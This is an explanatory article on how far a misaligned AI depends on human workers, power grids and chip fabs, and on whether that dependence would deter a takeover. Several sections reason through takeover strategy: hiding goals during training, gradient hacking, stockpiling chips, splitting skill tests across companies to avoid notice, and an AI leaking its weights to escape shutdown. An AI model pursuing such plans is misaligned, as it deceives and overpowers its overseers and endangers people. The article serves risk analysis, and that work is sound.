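# Misaligned AI's dependence on human labor and physical infrastructure

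## What AI systems run on, and how soon it would fail without people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical machines. The largest systems use thousands of specialised chips in data centers, buildings full of computers that can draw as much electricity as a city. People make those chips, fuel the power plants and repair what breaks. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, have long worried that an AI system might turn against people. But an AI that killed the people who look after its hardware would soon lose the hardware as well. Some writers conclude that the danger is small until robots can take over the work. Others think an AI could avoid the problem, for instance by paying people to keep working or threatening them if they stop.

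A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming goals into them directly. They have a system attempt tasks, score the results and adjust it towards whatever scored well. A system trained to write programs that pass a set of tests may learn to write working programs, or it may learn to get the tests to pass by any means, and the two look alike until a case comes up where they differ. This definition excludes an AI that makes a mistake while trying to do what its users want, and an AI that obeys a criminal.

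Takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world's major decisions and people cannot reverse it. It differs from human extinction because people may survive it, as a population can survive conquest. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could take over by outnumbering people and commanding more resources, provided they coordinated. They would outnumber people by running as many copies, and each copy needs chips and power.

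Conditional risk is the probability of a catastrophe given that someone has deployed a misaligned AI, meaning put it to use. It is one of two factors in the overall risk from this source:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned AI deployed) × P(catastrophe | misaligned AI deployed)

Multiplying invented figures of 20% for the first factor and 10% for the second gives an overall risk of 2%. An AI's need for human labor does not affect the first factor, whether developers build and release a misaligned system, so it can affect the overall risk only through the second.

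### The AI production stack, from mine to data center

The AI production stack is everything it takes to run and replace AI hardware, from mines, chip factories and power plants to data centers and the people who work in them. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive atlas, divides it into ten layers with 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Every layer is already partly automated, but none runs without people.

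AI hardware starts with mines and refineries, where people blast and haul ore and run the furnaces and chemical baths that purify it. Chipmaking needs unusually pure materials. The quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon comes mostly from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng uses second-hand industry figures to put China's share at 60–70% of mining and 85–90% of processing. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied roughly half of the neon gas for chipmaking lasers, as a by-product of its steel mills. Chipmakers got through the loss of that supply by recycling gas and finding other sellers. Losing a major supplier therefore does not always stop production, but in this case people had to do the work of replacing it.

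AI systems also depend on the machines that make chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, builds the scanners that do this. Inside each scanner, a laser from the German firm Trumpf strikes 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, and mirrors from Zeiss steer it. ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, by dnhkng's count. Four other companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) supply most of the other chipmaking equipment. Technicians assemble these machines, and field engineers service them for as long as they run.

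The factories that use the machines are known as fabs. Most of the world's leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan and belong to one company, TSMC. A new one costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to dnhkng, and a working one uses 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day. Process engineers continually adjust temperatures, timings and chemical mixtures, and much of what they know is not written down. As evidence, dnhkng compares TSMC with Samsung, which buys the same ASML scanners. At the 5-nanometer generation, 80–90% or more of TSMC's chips reportedly worked, against fewer than half of Samsung's. These figures are uncertain because chipmakers seldom publish them. But TSMC also sends the engineers for its Arizona fab to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of hands-on training, which suggests that manuals are not enough.

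An AI processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), cannot work without memory beside it. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that GPUs use, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the current shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027, even with people working as hard as they can to end it.

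Electricity comes from outside the chip industry. Control-room staff balance supply against demand, crews repair lines, and miners, drillers and drivers supply fuel. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most large gas turbines, and China leads in solar panels, switchgear and high-voltage transformers, as Patel and Dean (2025) describe in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Buyers wait years for large transformers because of a backlog.

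Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency had projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, but its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised that to about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). AI accounts for most of the growth. The IEA has counted 93 large "AI factories", data centers used only for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Running at full capacity all year, those sites would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025.

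Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The IEA estimates that an advanced server rack the size of a refrigerator will soon give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Technicians treat the cooling water, change filters and fix leaks. Others maintain the network, from the switches inside the building to the submarine cables that carry about 99% of international internet traffic. Specialised ships repair those cables when they break.

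People work most directly with AI hardware in data centers. Patel and Dean put the construction workforce at over 5,000 for the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and extrapolate that building 100 gigawatts of new data centers would take about 417,000 people. A finished site employs far fewer, mostly technicians who swap failed parts, though current staffing does not establish how small that workforce could become.

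### If all human work stopped

Suppose everyone in the world stops working on the same day. The effect on the machines is the same whether people have died or are only unable to come to work.

No country has ever left its grid unattended, so estimates of how long one would last are based on how each kind of plant gets its fuel. A coal plant keeps weeks of coal in its yard, but somebody has to drive the machines that push it towards the boiler, and the bunkers next to the boiler hold roughly a day's supply. A gas plant draws on a pipeline that operators run largely by remote control. It might continue for days, perhaps two weeks, until a compressor or turbine trips and nobody resets it. A nuclear reactor holds more than a year of fuel, but its safety systems shut it down when there is a serious disturbance on the grid, and operators have to restart it. Many hydroelectric stations already run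 with nobody on site and could continue for weeks or months. Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel, but most switch off when the grid around them loses power.

The grid would fail sooner than its hardiest power plants. Supply has to match demand from second to second, each plant that drops out adds to the strain on the others, and people have to restart the system piece by piece after a blackout. A grid that runs mostly on coal would probably go dark in a day or two. One that runs mostly on gas could last up to two weeks, and one with plenty of hydropower perhaps longer. The countries with the most AI hardware are at the short end of that range. In the IEA projections that Kitson reports, gas supplies around 60% of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030, and coal supplies nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centers.

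When the grid fails, batteries power a data center for some minutes while its diesel generators start. Operators commonly store one to three days of diesel and rely on trucks to bring more. The newest AI sites are adding much bigger batteries, mainly to absorb sudden swings in load, which can exceed half of a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that 20–25 gigawatts of these batteries will be installed worldwide by 2030, but that figure measures how fast they can discharge, not how long they would last.

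When the power fails, cooling stops, and densely packed servers overheat within minutes and shut themselves off. If the power stayed on, the pumps and chillers would run until a leak, a clogged filter or a worn bearing stopped them. Some sites cool by evaporating water, so they would lose cooling when the local waterworks failed. A reasonable guess is that cooling would last weeks to months if the power stayed on.

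Developers measure how often servers fail because a failure during the training of a large model costs them money. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributes 78% of them to hardware. The paper's estimate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes.

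The machines are less fragile than numbers like these make them look. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work in lockstep, so a single fault halts the whole job. A finished model runs on a small group of servers, and a fault elsewhere does not affect it. Many faults also leave the hardware undamaged. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Software can restart the jobs. It can also find and isolate bad servers, and much of Meta's software already does this. The hardest cases for Salpekar and colleagues were silent arithmetic errors, where they traced 37 interruptions to seven machines after investigations that took from hours to several days. A capable AI could do that diagnostic work from a computer, but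 removing the faulty board is physical work.

Meta's rate gives a rough lower limit on how long the servers would last. If every hardware interruption permanently disabled a server, half of the servers would be gone after about 13 months. If restarts restored the same share of servers as at ByteDance, that would take 16 months, and with the 73% share it would take nearly four years. Both shares include software faults, which biases these longer estimates upward. On the other hand, *Leto* counts any failure that needs a hardware reset as one a restart cannot fix, although software can often trigger the reset. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job, but technicians were maintaining the cooling systems.

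The network inside the building would fail more slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) includes figures from Alibaba showing that each month, 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail and 0.051% of the switches suffer a critical error or crash. Both rates are well under 1% a year. Data centers also have some spare capacity. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to absorb GPU failures. Technicians restore this capacity by repairing machines, so without them it would eventually run out.

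Sources disagree on how long the GPUs themselves last. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, gave 5 to 7 years. Tom's Hardware relayed a much shorter figure, one to three years, from an unnamed Google architect. The same article has better evidence, an annual failure rate of about 9% calculated from Meta's Llama 3 failures. At that rate, half the GPUs would still be working after seven years. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a mean time between failures of 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most commodity GPUs, which implies that half would fail within six to eight years. Some of those failures need only a restart, so both figures probably understate how long GPUs last.

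Estimates of how long GPUs last differ widely, even when they use data from the same machine, the Titan supercomputer, which ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a loss of 30% a year, based on a study that found Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* instead uses Titan's survival curves, which show over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled cages still working at three years. At six years, the share ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to over 60% in the warmest. An average over failed GPUs leaves out those that never failed, which may explain part of the gap, and temperature explains some of the rest. Goedecke grants that newer GPUs draw more power and could be less reliable, and *Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory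 errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. Still, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, a model introduced in 2020.

When the business press reports short lifetimes for AI chips, it usually means how long they stay profitable. Fortune (2026) quotes figures showing that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites one estimate that chips can last 5 to 10 years physically, compared with 3 to 5 years economically. The physical lifetime is the relevant one here, because an AI with no prospect of new chips would have no reason to retire an old one for being outdated.

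Production of replacement chips at a fab would stop within hours or days, as power, water or chemicals failed or a machine needed attention, and the half-finished wafers on the line would spoil. Restarting would be slow even with a willing workforce. dnhkng gives two to three years for approving a new supplier of chipmaking chemicals and seven to ten for building a rare-earth processing plant. In the table, the times for the grid, backup power and cooling are judgments, and those for servers and GPUs follow from the failure rates above.

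| Type of loss | What fails | Time after all human work stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hardware runs down | Grid, mostly coal | 1–2 days | Nobody moves coal to the boilers |
| Existing hardware runs down | Grid, mostly gas | Days to two weeks | Compressors and turbines trip and stay off |
| Existing hardware runs down | Grid, mostly hydropower | Weeks, perhaps months | Unrepaired faults on lines and in turbines |
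| Existing hardware runs down | Backup power on site | 1–3 days after the grid fails | The diesel runs out |
| Existing hardware runs down | Cooling, if power lasts | Weeks to months | Leaks, clogged filters, lack of water |
| Existing hardware runs down | Servers, if power and cooling last | Half gone in 1–4 years | Failed parts stay in place |
| Existing hardware runs down | GPUs, if everything around them lasts | Half gone in 6–8 years (about 2 at *GATE*'s rate, over 10 on Titan's best survival figures) | Wear and heat |
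| Ability to replace hardware ends | Supply of new chips | Hours to days | Fabs and their suppliers stop |

### Sites with their own power

Some of the newest data centers generate their own electricity, because a new connection to the American grid can take more than five years. Patel and Dean name Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus as examples. Most such projects burn gas. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, and calculates that a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses. If the mechanics were gone, a spare turbine could take over when another failed. But other people maintain the wells, pipelines and compressor stations that supply the gas, so such a site might outlast the grid by weeks or months, though probably not by years.

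Solar panels and batteries would do more to keep AI systems running without people. Averaged over nights and seasons, a panel delivers 15–25% of its rated output, so a 1-gigawatt data center needs 4–7 gigawatts of panels and many batteries. Patel and Dean estimate that installing panels that follow the sun would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, while panels on fixed mounts would take perhaps 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Once installed, the panels need no fuel deliveries. Panels last for decades and batteries for ten years or more, though dust and failed inverters would reduce output.

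An AI at such a site could run only a few racks on a fraction of the panels, keep the other servers switched off as spares, and keep its chips cool so they last longer. The times in the first rows of the table would then increase from days to years, and wear on the cooling equipment, servers and GPUs would limit how long the AI could run.

Solar power would not change the last row, because panels in Texas do not power a fab in Taiwan, and a fab with its own panels would still lack quartz, neon, spare parts from ASML and the engineers who know the process. Without new chips, the stock could only shrink. If 9% of GPUs failed each year, 39% would remain after ten years and 15% after twenty, which would give AI systems a long time to look for a way to make more. They would need machines able to do the physical work of the whole stack, and informed people disagree widely about when such machines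 will exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that can sustain itself is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come.

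## The argument that a misaligned AI cannot afford to act against people

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" within one second. In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Nobody has built anything like this, but Yudkowsky argues that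 physics allows it.

AI Impacts replied in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) that both sides can lose a conflict, so an AI could make people lose without winning itself. AI Impacts calls killing everyone suicide for the AI, because today's AI hardware would fail without people.

The reply quotes only the end of Yudkowsky's passage. At the start, the AI acquires "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure", so it no longer needs people when it strikes. Yudkowsky explains how the machines would kill people in much more detail than how the AI would keep its own hardware running, but the two sides are describing different situations. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three possibilities. An AI without robots could kill everybody and itself, or it could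 rule the world by enslaving people. Only an AI that wants to go on ruling after everyone is dead needs infrastructure that works without them. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could build that infrastructure quickly and in secret. If he is wrong, an AI that wants to survive has to take the AI Impacts argument seriously.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
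2. It can achieve them only if its hardware keeps working.
3. The hardware needs human work.
4. Attacking people would end that work.
5. The AI knows this and acts on it.

Conclusion: the AI waits until it can do without human work.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The five premises show that attacking would harm the AI's interests, but waiting may harm them too, and the AI has reason to wait only if waiting would do less harm. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that waiting is safer for the AI. AI Impacts assumes this premise, which is one of the argument's weakest points.

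### AI systems that do not need to last

Premise 1 fails for an AI with short-term goals. In a report on scheming, which is when an AI fakes good behavior during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith discusses systems that might care only about their reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as one unit. He thinks they would plausibly try to seize control of the process that assigns the reward. Such a system loses nothing if the diesel runs out three days after the episode ends.

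AI Impacts accepts that the argument does not apply to these systems, but sees less reason to fear them. Researchers expect AIs with very different long-term goals to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. An AI with no long-term goals has less use for power and little time to prepare a worldwide attack. This answer is reasonable for attacks that take months to plan, but weaker if the AI already has access to the means of doing great damage.

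Premise 2 fails for an AI that wants something its own shutdown would not undo. Such an AI might want a certain group of people never to hold power again, or want all human life to end. Once it succeeded, it would no longer need its hardware. AI Impacts concedes the point and compares this case to murder-suicide among people, which is real but seems a smaller problem than killing for power. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody knows how often training would produce such goals.

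Even an AI with no wish to survive needs its hardware for as long as the attack takes. The Sociable, reporting on a study of extinction risk by the research institute RAND, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: that objective, access to key computer systems that control physical equipment, the ability to persuade, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. The last matters because a pandemic would probably miss some isolated communities, and the AI would have to find and kill the survivors. By then the grid might have failed for lack of staff. Indifference to survival therefore makes a sudden mass killing more likely, but it does not help an AI kill the people who survive it.

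### Whether an attack would end the work

Premise 3 is true today, but premise 4 is too broad, because an AI could attack some people and spare the ones it needs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses in her discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only about 1% of the world's population. An attack on one government, or on a region that plays no part in AI production, might hardly affect the supply of chips and power.

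Killing nearly everyone while sparing the right people would be much harder. A plague that left 1% of people alive at random would leave, on average, one member of a hundred-person engineering team. The survivors would also have to live where the work is. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee points out that if AI systems need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The AI would have to choose the survivors in advance, protect and feed them, and get them to work for it. AI Impacts thinks persuading or enslaving all these survivors would be significantly harder than winning over a small, selected group, because they are spread across countries and perhaps across ideologies.

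AI Impacts gives two responses to the idea that the AI could learn to do the work itself. The first is that relying on untested skills is risky. An AI could not be confident of rebuilding its whole supply chain until it had tried, and an AI with long-term goals would be risking its entire future on the attempt. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk without removing it, because most people already have such hands and still need long practice to learn a trade.

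The second answer is that people would notice the practice. They can see whether an AI is making chips or maintaining its own electric grid much more easily than they can tell what it wants, which it can hide. Even experts may be unable to tell whether a superintelligent system is deceiving them. AI Impacts adds that people might ask an AI to prove it could reproduce itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), but that this request would be obviously dangerous.

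However, people might see the AI practicing and welcome it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can handle it, because that would make production faster and cheaper. A misaligned AI could then learn chipmaking while working for paying customers, with engineers correcting its mistakes. But while a company might pay an AI to run a fab with all its suppliers in place, it has no commercial reason to pay for a rehearsal of restarting mines, refineries and fabs after everyone has died. The AI would still be taking a risk by acting against people, though each automated factory would reduce that risk.

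A commenter on the AI Impacts post agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days and finds it interesting to ask how many more. But the commenter argues that the post was written without any effort to imagine being the AI and wanting to solve these problems, so it overstates them by missing "obvious partial mitigations".

Before attacking, an AI could stockpile chips and spare parts and move to a solar-powered site. It could also have different companies test different skills, so that nobody sees the whole plan. These measures would not make it self-sufficient, but they would give it time to make the first replacement chip. If 9% of its GPUs fail each year, doubling the initial stock keeps the stock above any given size for about seven more years. At the 30% annual loss that the *GATE* model assumes, doubling the stock adds only about two years.

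Given this complaint, premise 4 supports the argument only if an attack would stop the fabs for longer than the AI's reserves would last, and the AI believes it would. People might detect the AI's stockpiling, but buying chips and building solar farms look like ordinary business.

### AI systems that get it wrong

The risk of relying on untested skills deters only an AI that recognizes it. An AI that overestimated its abilities might kill everyone, then fail to restart chip production and shut down for good a decade later.

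Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay about AI systems just capable enough to attempt a takeover, disagree about how likely such errors are. One expects some of these systems to break out early whether or not that makes sense, and others to wait when they should act. Another replies that an AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational, although weaker systems may well act recklessly before one exists. The first commenter agrees that such an AI would probably understand the world rationally, but doubts that this rationality extends to how it relates to its own values and to later versions of itself.

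That exception matters because the decision to wait depends on those judgments. An AI can know a great deal about power grids and still misjudge whether its successor will share its goals. Training also gives it far more practice with engineering questions, which have checkable answers, than with deciding when to betray its developers.

### Reasons to act early

The missing sixth premise was that waiting is safer for the AI than attacking. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues against this premise at length. Suppose a misaligned AI is still in training and hides its goals until it is stronger. Further training may change those goals. Developers may also apply new safety methods or drop the model for a better one. In each case, the AI loses the chance it was waiting for.

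Some researchers think an AI's goals would survive training if it performed well purely because it understood what training rewards. Its deeper goal would then make no difference to its score, so training would put no pressure on that goal to change. The essay answers that there would be no pressure to preserve the goal either, and training might change it by accident. An AI might try to protect its goal by steering its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but this may be very hard. An AI that learned to do this before it could attempt a takeover could wait, but one that became capable of a takeover first might have to act before training changed its goals.

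The essay describes the choice as a race between "goal decay" and the AI's improving chance of success. Waiting makes an attack more likely to work but less likely to serve the AI's present goals, so the best time to act may come before the AI is ready. The AI might accept one slight change in its goals, but after several such changes it may no longer want to carry out the original plan.

According to the essay, the risks outside training are probably smaller but harder for the AI to avoid. Companies retire models, change leadership and run into trouble. Even an AI that had fully protected its goals would face some chance each year of losing its opportunity.

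A commenter doubts that AI systems will have fixed goals or rebel to protect such goals. This objection weakens the case for acting early, but it also weakens premise 1, since an AI without stable goals has less reason to preserve itself for the long term.

The prospect of rival AI systems gives a misaligned AI another reason to act against people. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could threaten the first. Stopping people early might be easier than building infrastructure that could withstand whatever they make next. But an AI that still depends on people needs the same factories that supply its rivals, because they make its replacement chips. Wrecking them would leave it with only the chips it already had.

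An AI can act early without trying to kill anyone. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, follows a misaligned system called Agent-4 that expects its company to discover its misalignment and shut it down or retrain it. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and forms an alliance with the leading Chinese AI. After the US president orders its shutdown, it spreads its weights across the internet and offers its help to dozens of governments. At each step it gains data centers that people maintain for it. A story cannot show how likely this is, but it does show how an AI that depends on people could still act early. Such an AI has reason to keep its workers alive while escaping its developers' control, because it fears they will replace it.

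Cotra similarly thinks, as she writes in her newsletter, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still needing people for important physical tasks. She suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would take steps towards needing people less, and that people could watch for those steps.

A misaligned AI also has options besides attacking and hiding. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI no stronger than the rest of the world combined would be more likely to trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values. These options suit a dependent AI particularly well because they leave its supply chain intact. But they require it to reveal that its goals differ from those of its developers, who might respond by retraining it.

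### Being unable to win and having reason to wait

People who say that an AI cannot harm the people it needs often combine two claims. One is that an attack would fail whatever the AI wanted. The other is that the AI could carry out the attack but has a reason not to do so yet. A sentence in Cotra's newsletter contains both. She writes that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they wiped out every last person, which sounds like a limit on what they could do. But her explanation, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us", is a reason for them to hold back.

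In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that an AI could not win a war against people. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realize what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could produce many small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment. Lee concluded that people would notice and stop any such project long before it threatened the world.

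Lee's readers objected that an AI would not need many accomplices who knew what they were helping it do. It could earn money online and use it to hire people remotely. Warehouse staff already follow packing instructions from software, and drivers follow directions from navigation apps. Lee found these good examples but had trouble seeing how anyone could use traffic jams and consumer drones to take control of the world. He also agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, so he proposed keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

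Kraus (2025) likewise treats success as uncertain in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that even a superhuman system might struggle to invent new weapons quickly or to defeat billions of people and other AI agents who oppose it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND also argues that causing extinction would be hard.

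These arguments about winning would apply even to an AI that didn't care whether its hardware kept running. The AI Impacts argument, by contrast, could hold even if killing everyone were easy. If an AI had a pathogen ready to release and nobody could stop it, Lee's point about factory permits would be irrelevant, and the AI's need for technicians might be the only thing holding it back.

An AI that is unable to win will fail even if it is reckless or misjudges its chances, although people may die in the attempt. If an AI has reason to wait because it depends on people, that protects them only while it cares about the future, judges its dependence correctly and expects to survive the wait. People can also lose one protection before the other. An AI with better weapons or wider access to military systems could become able to win while it still needed technicians, or better robots could replace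 the technicians while armies could still defeat it.

### What has to happen during the delay

If an AI is only waiting, its dependence on people delays an attack but doesn't make the AI less misaligned. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* says an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, because people would probably never regain control and it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. On that view, the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is little comfort once an AI has taken over.

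Waiting also gives the AI time to reduce its need for people. It could help design robots and automate factories while appearing to serve its owners, who would pay for the machines. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online resources for Chapter 5 of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". If they are right, an AI would keep human workers only until it had something more efficient.

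A delay helps people if they use it to find the misaligned AI and then retrain it, replace it or restrict it enough to prevent the harm. As an invented example, if people have a 10% chance of doing this each year and the AI waits ten years, the chance that they still haven't succeeded is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a 1% chance each year, it is about 90%. With no chance, the delay gives people ten more years of life but does not reduce the eventual danger. If people replace the AI, the new system must not be misaligned too, or it would start waiting in turn.

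Kraus describes several ways to use the time. Developers could protect their models better against theft and have cheaper AI systems monitor the more capable ones for signs of malice. They could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Visible accidents or job losses might push governments to regulate. Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, so a method that works on those may fail on the first system that is strong enough. Kraus replies that they never explain why the change between the two should be so abrupt. If abilities grow gradually, lessons from weaker systems are more likely to carry over, and extra years would help more.

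The tests that make a delay useful to people could also bring the attack forward, because an AI that expects to be exposed has less to gain from waiting. *Can the AI afford to wait?* finds some hope in this, since an AI that acts in a hurry may be weak enough to defeat. But it also raises the question of how people would prevent a later and better attempt after defeating the first.

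## Degrees of independence and the catastrophes each allows

An AI that waits until it no longer needs people has to judge when it has reached that point. How long it must wait depends on its goal, because it needs less independence to rule people than to survive after they are gone.

Cotra proposed the most demanding standard in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with their supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

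Cotra counts an AI as self-sufficient only if the machinery it needs is already in place. Suppose an AI could run every power plant through robots, but people are still doing the repairs when a plague kills everyone. The AI knows how to do the repairs but has no robots at the plants. Cotra would not call it self-sufficient, although she allows that it might find a creative solution. Meeting her standard therefore depends on how widely companies have deployed AI as well as on how capable it is.

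The AI population also has to grow. At first, an AI could fit more copies of itself on the same chips by writing more efficient code. Once those gains ran out, it would need more mines, fabs, buildings and power plants. Cotra requires the growth to continue until it reaches physical limits, so the AI would have to replace materials that became scarce, cope with its own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

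An AI could survive without growing. For example, an AI with a million GPUs might lose 9% of them a year while its robots make 50,000 new ones. It would lose 90,000 in the first year, and its stock would shrink until annual losses fell to match production, at about 556,000 GPUs (50,000 ÷ 0.09). If the robots could also keep the factories in repair, the AI could run at that size for centuries after humanity was gone, even though it would fail Cotra's test.

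A later post in Planned Obsolescence adds a scale based on what would happen to an industry if people left it. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however little. Farming has not reached this level, because tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously but would harvest nothing without operators. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. Adequacy in AI production is close to bare self-sufficiency, but an industry can produce something without growing, as the AI with 556,000 GPUs shows. Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

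People and the AI might both fail to notice when machines become adequate to run an industry without human labor. Companies have no reason to hand an industry over to machines that can only just run it, so nobody would test whether they can. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people fill some gaps, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

### How few people would be enough

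Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker ones will probably matter more for policy. One is the minimum workforce, the smallest number of people whose work a given population of AI systems needs to keep running. Lee agreed with Cotra's guess of tens of millions today, but neither had a count to base it on. Cotra would like a map of the whole AI production stack that shows how many people could die without affecting the AIs and how that number changes from year to year, but nobody has made one.

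The number of people a misaligned AI would need depends on what it is trying to keep running. A small crew could maintain one solar-powered data center for years, while tens of millions is a guess at the number of people in the entire supply chain for today's AI systems. A fair count would also include the people who support these workers, since a thousand chip engineers cannot live at a fab without others to grow their food, treat their illnesses and repair their water pipes.

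The minimum number of human workers an AI needs determines how much of society it has to keep intact. If it needs millions, it also needs functioning cities and trade between countries. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra raises a different danger once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, which is that a small group of defectors or coerced people might be enough.

Lee doubts that the number will fall so far while people are still needed at all. When Cotra asked him to imagine millions of robots doing nearly everything and only thousands of people doing the rest, he answered that the remaining work is scattered. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole or squeeze through the crawl space, and a robot that does 99% of each job still needs a person at each place for the last 1%. He also pointed out that an AI that needed only a thousand workers could use bad robots that broke down every week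 and keep replacing them. If he is right, the human workforce might stay in the millions for a long time and then drop quickly to zero, with little time when a few hundred captives could do all the work the AI still needed from people.

Workers' skill matters as much as their number. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. An AI that had only the machines and textbooks would need particular skilled workers, who could stop a fab by walking out.

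AI-directed labor would remove that leverage. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee expects this to become possible at least a decade before robots can affordably do everything people can, although he hopes people would refuse to live like that. An AI that could direct anyone would no longer need to choose survivors by trade or protect irreplaceable experts. It could replace a worker who refused with almost any other healthy adult, provided it could get one to the right place.

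### Closure and the last few percent

An AI with no human workers would still need parts. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, using a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe and a device that copies those instructions for the offspring. He imagined the machine surrounded by ready-made parts, so it never had to manufacture any.

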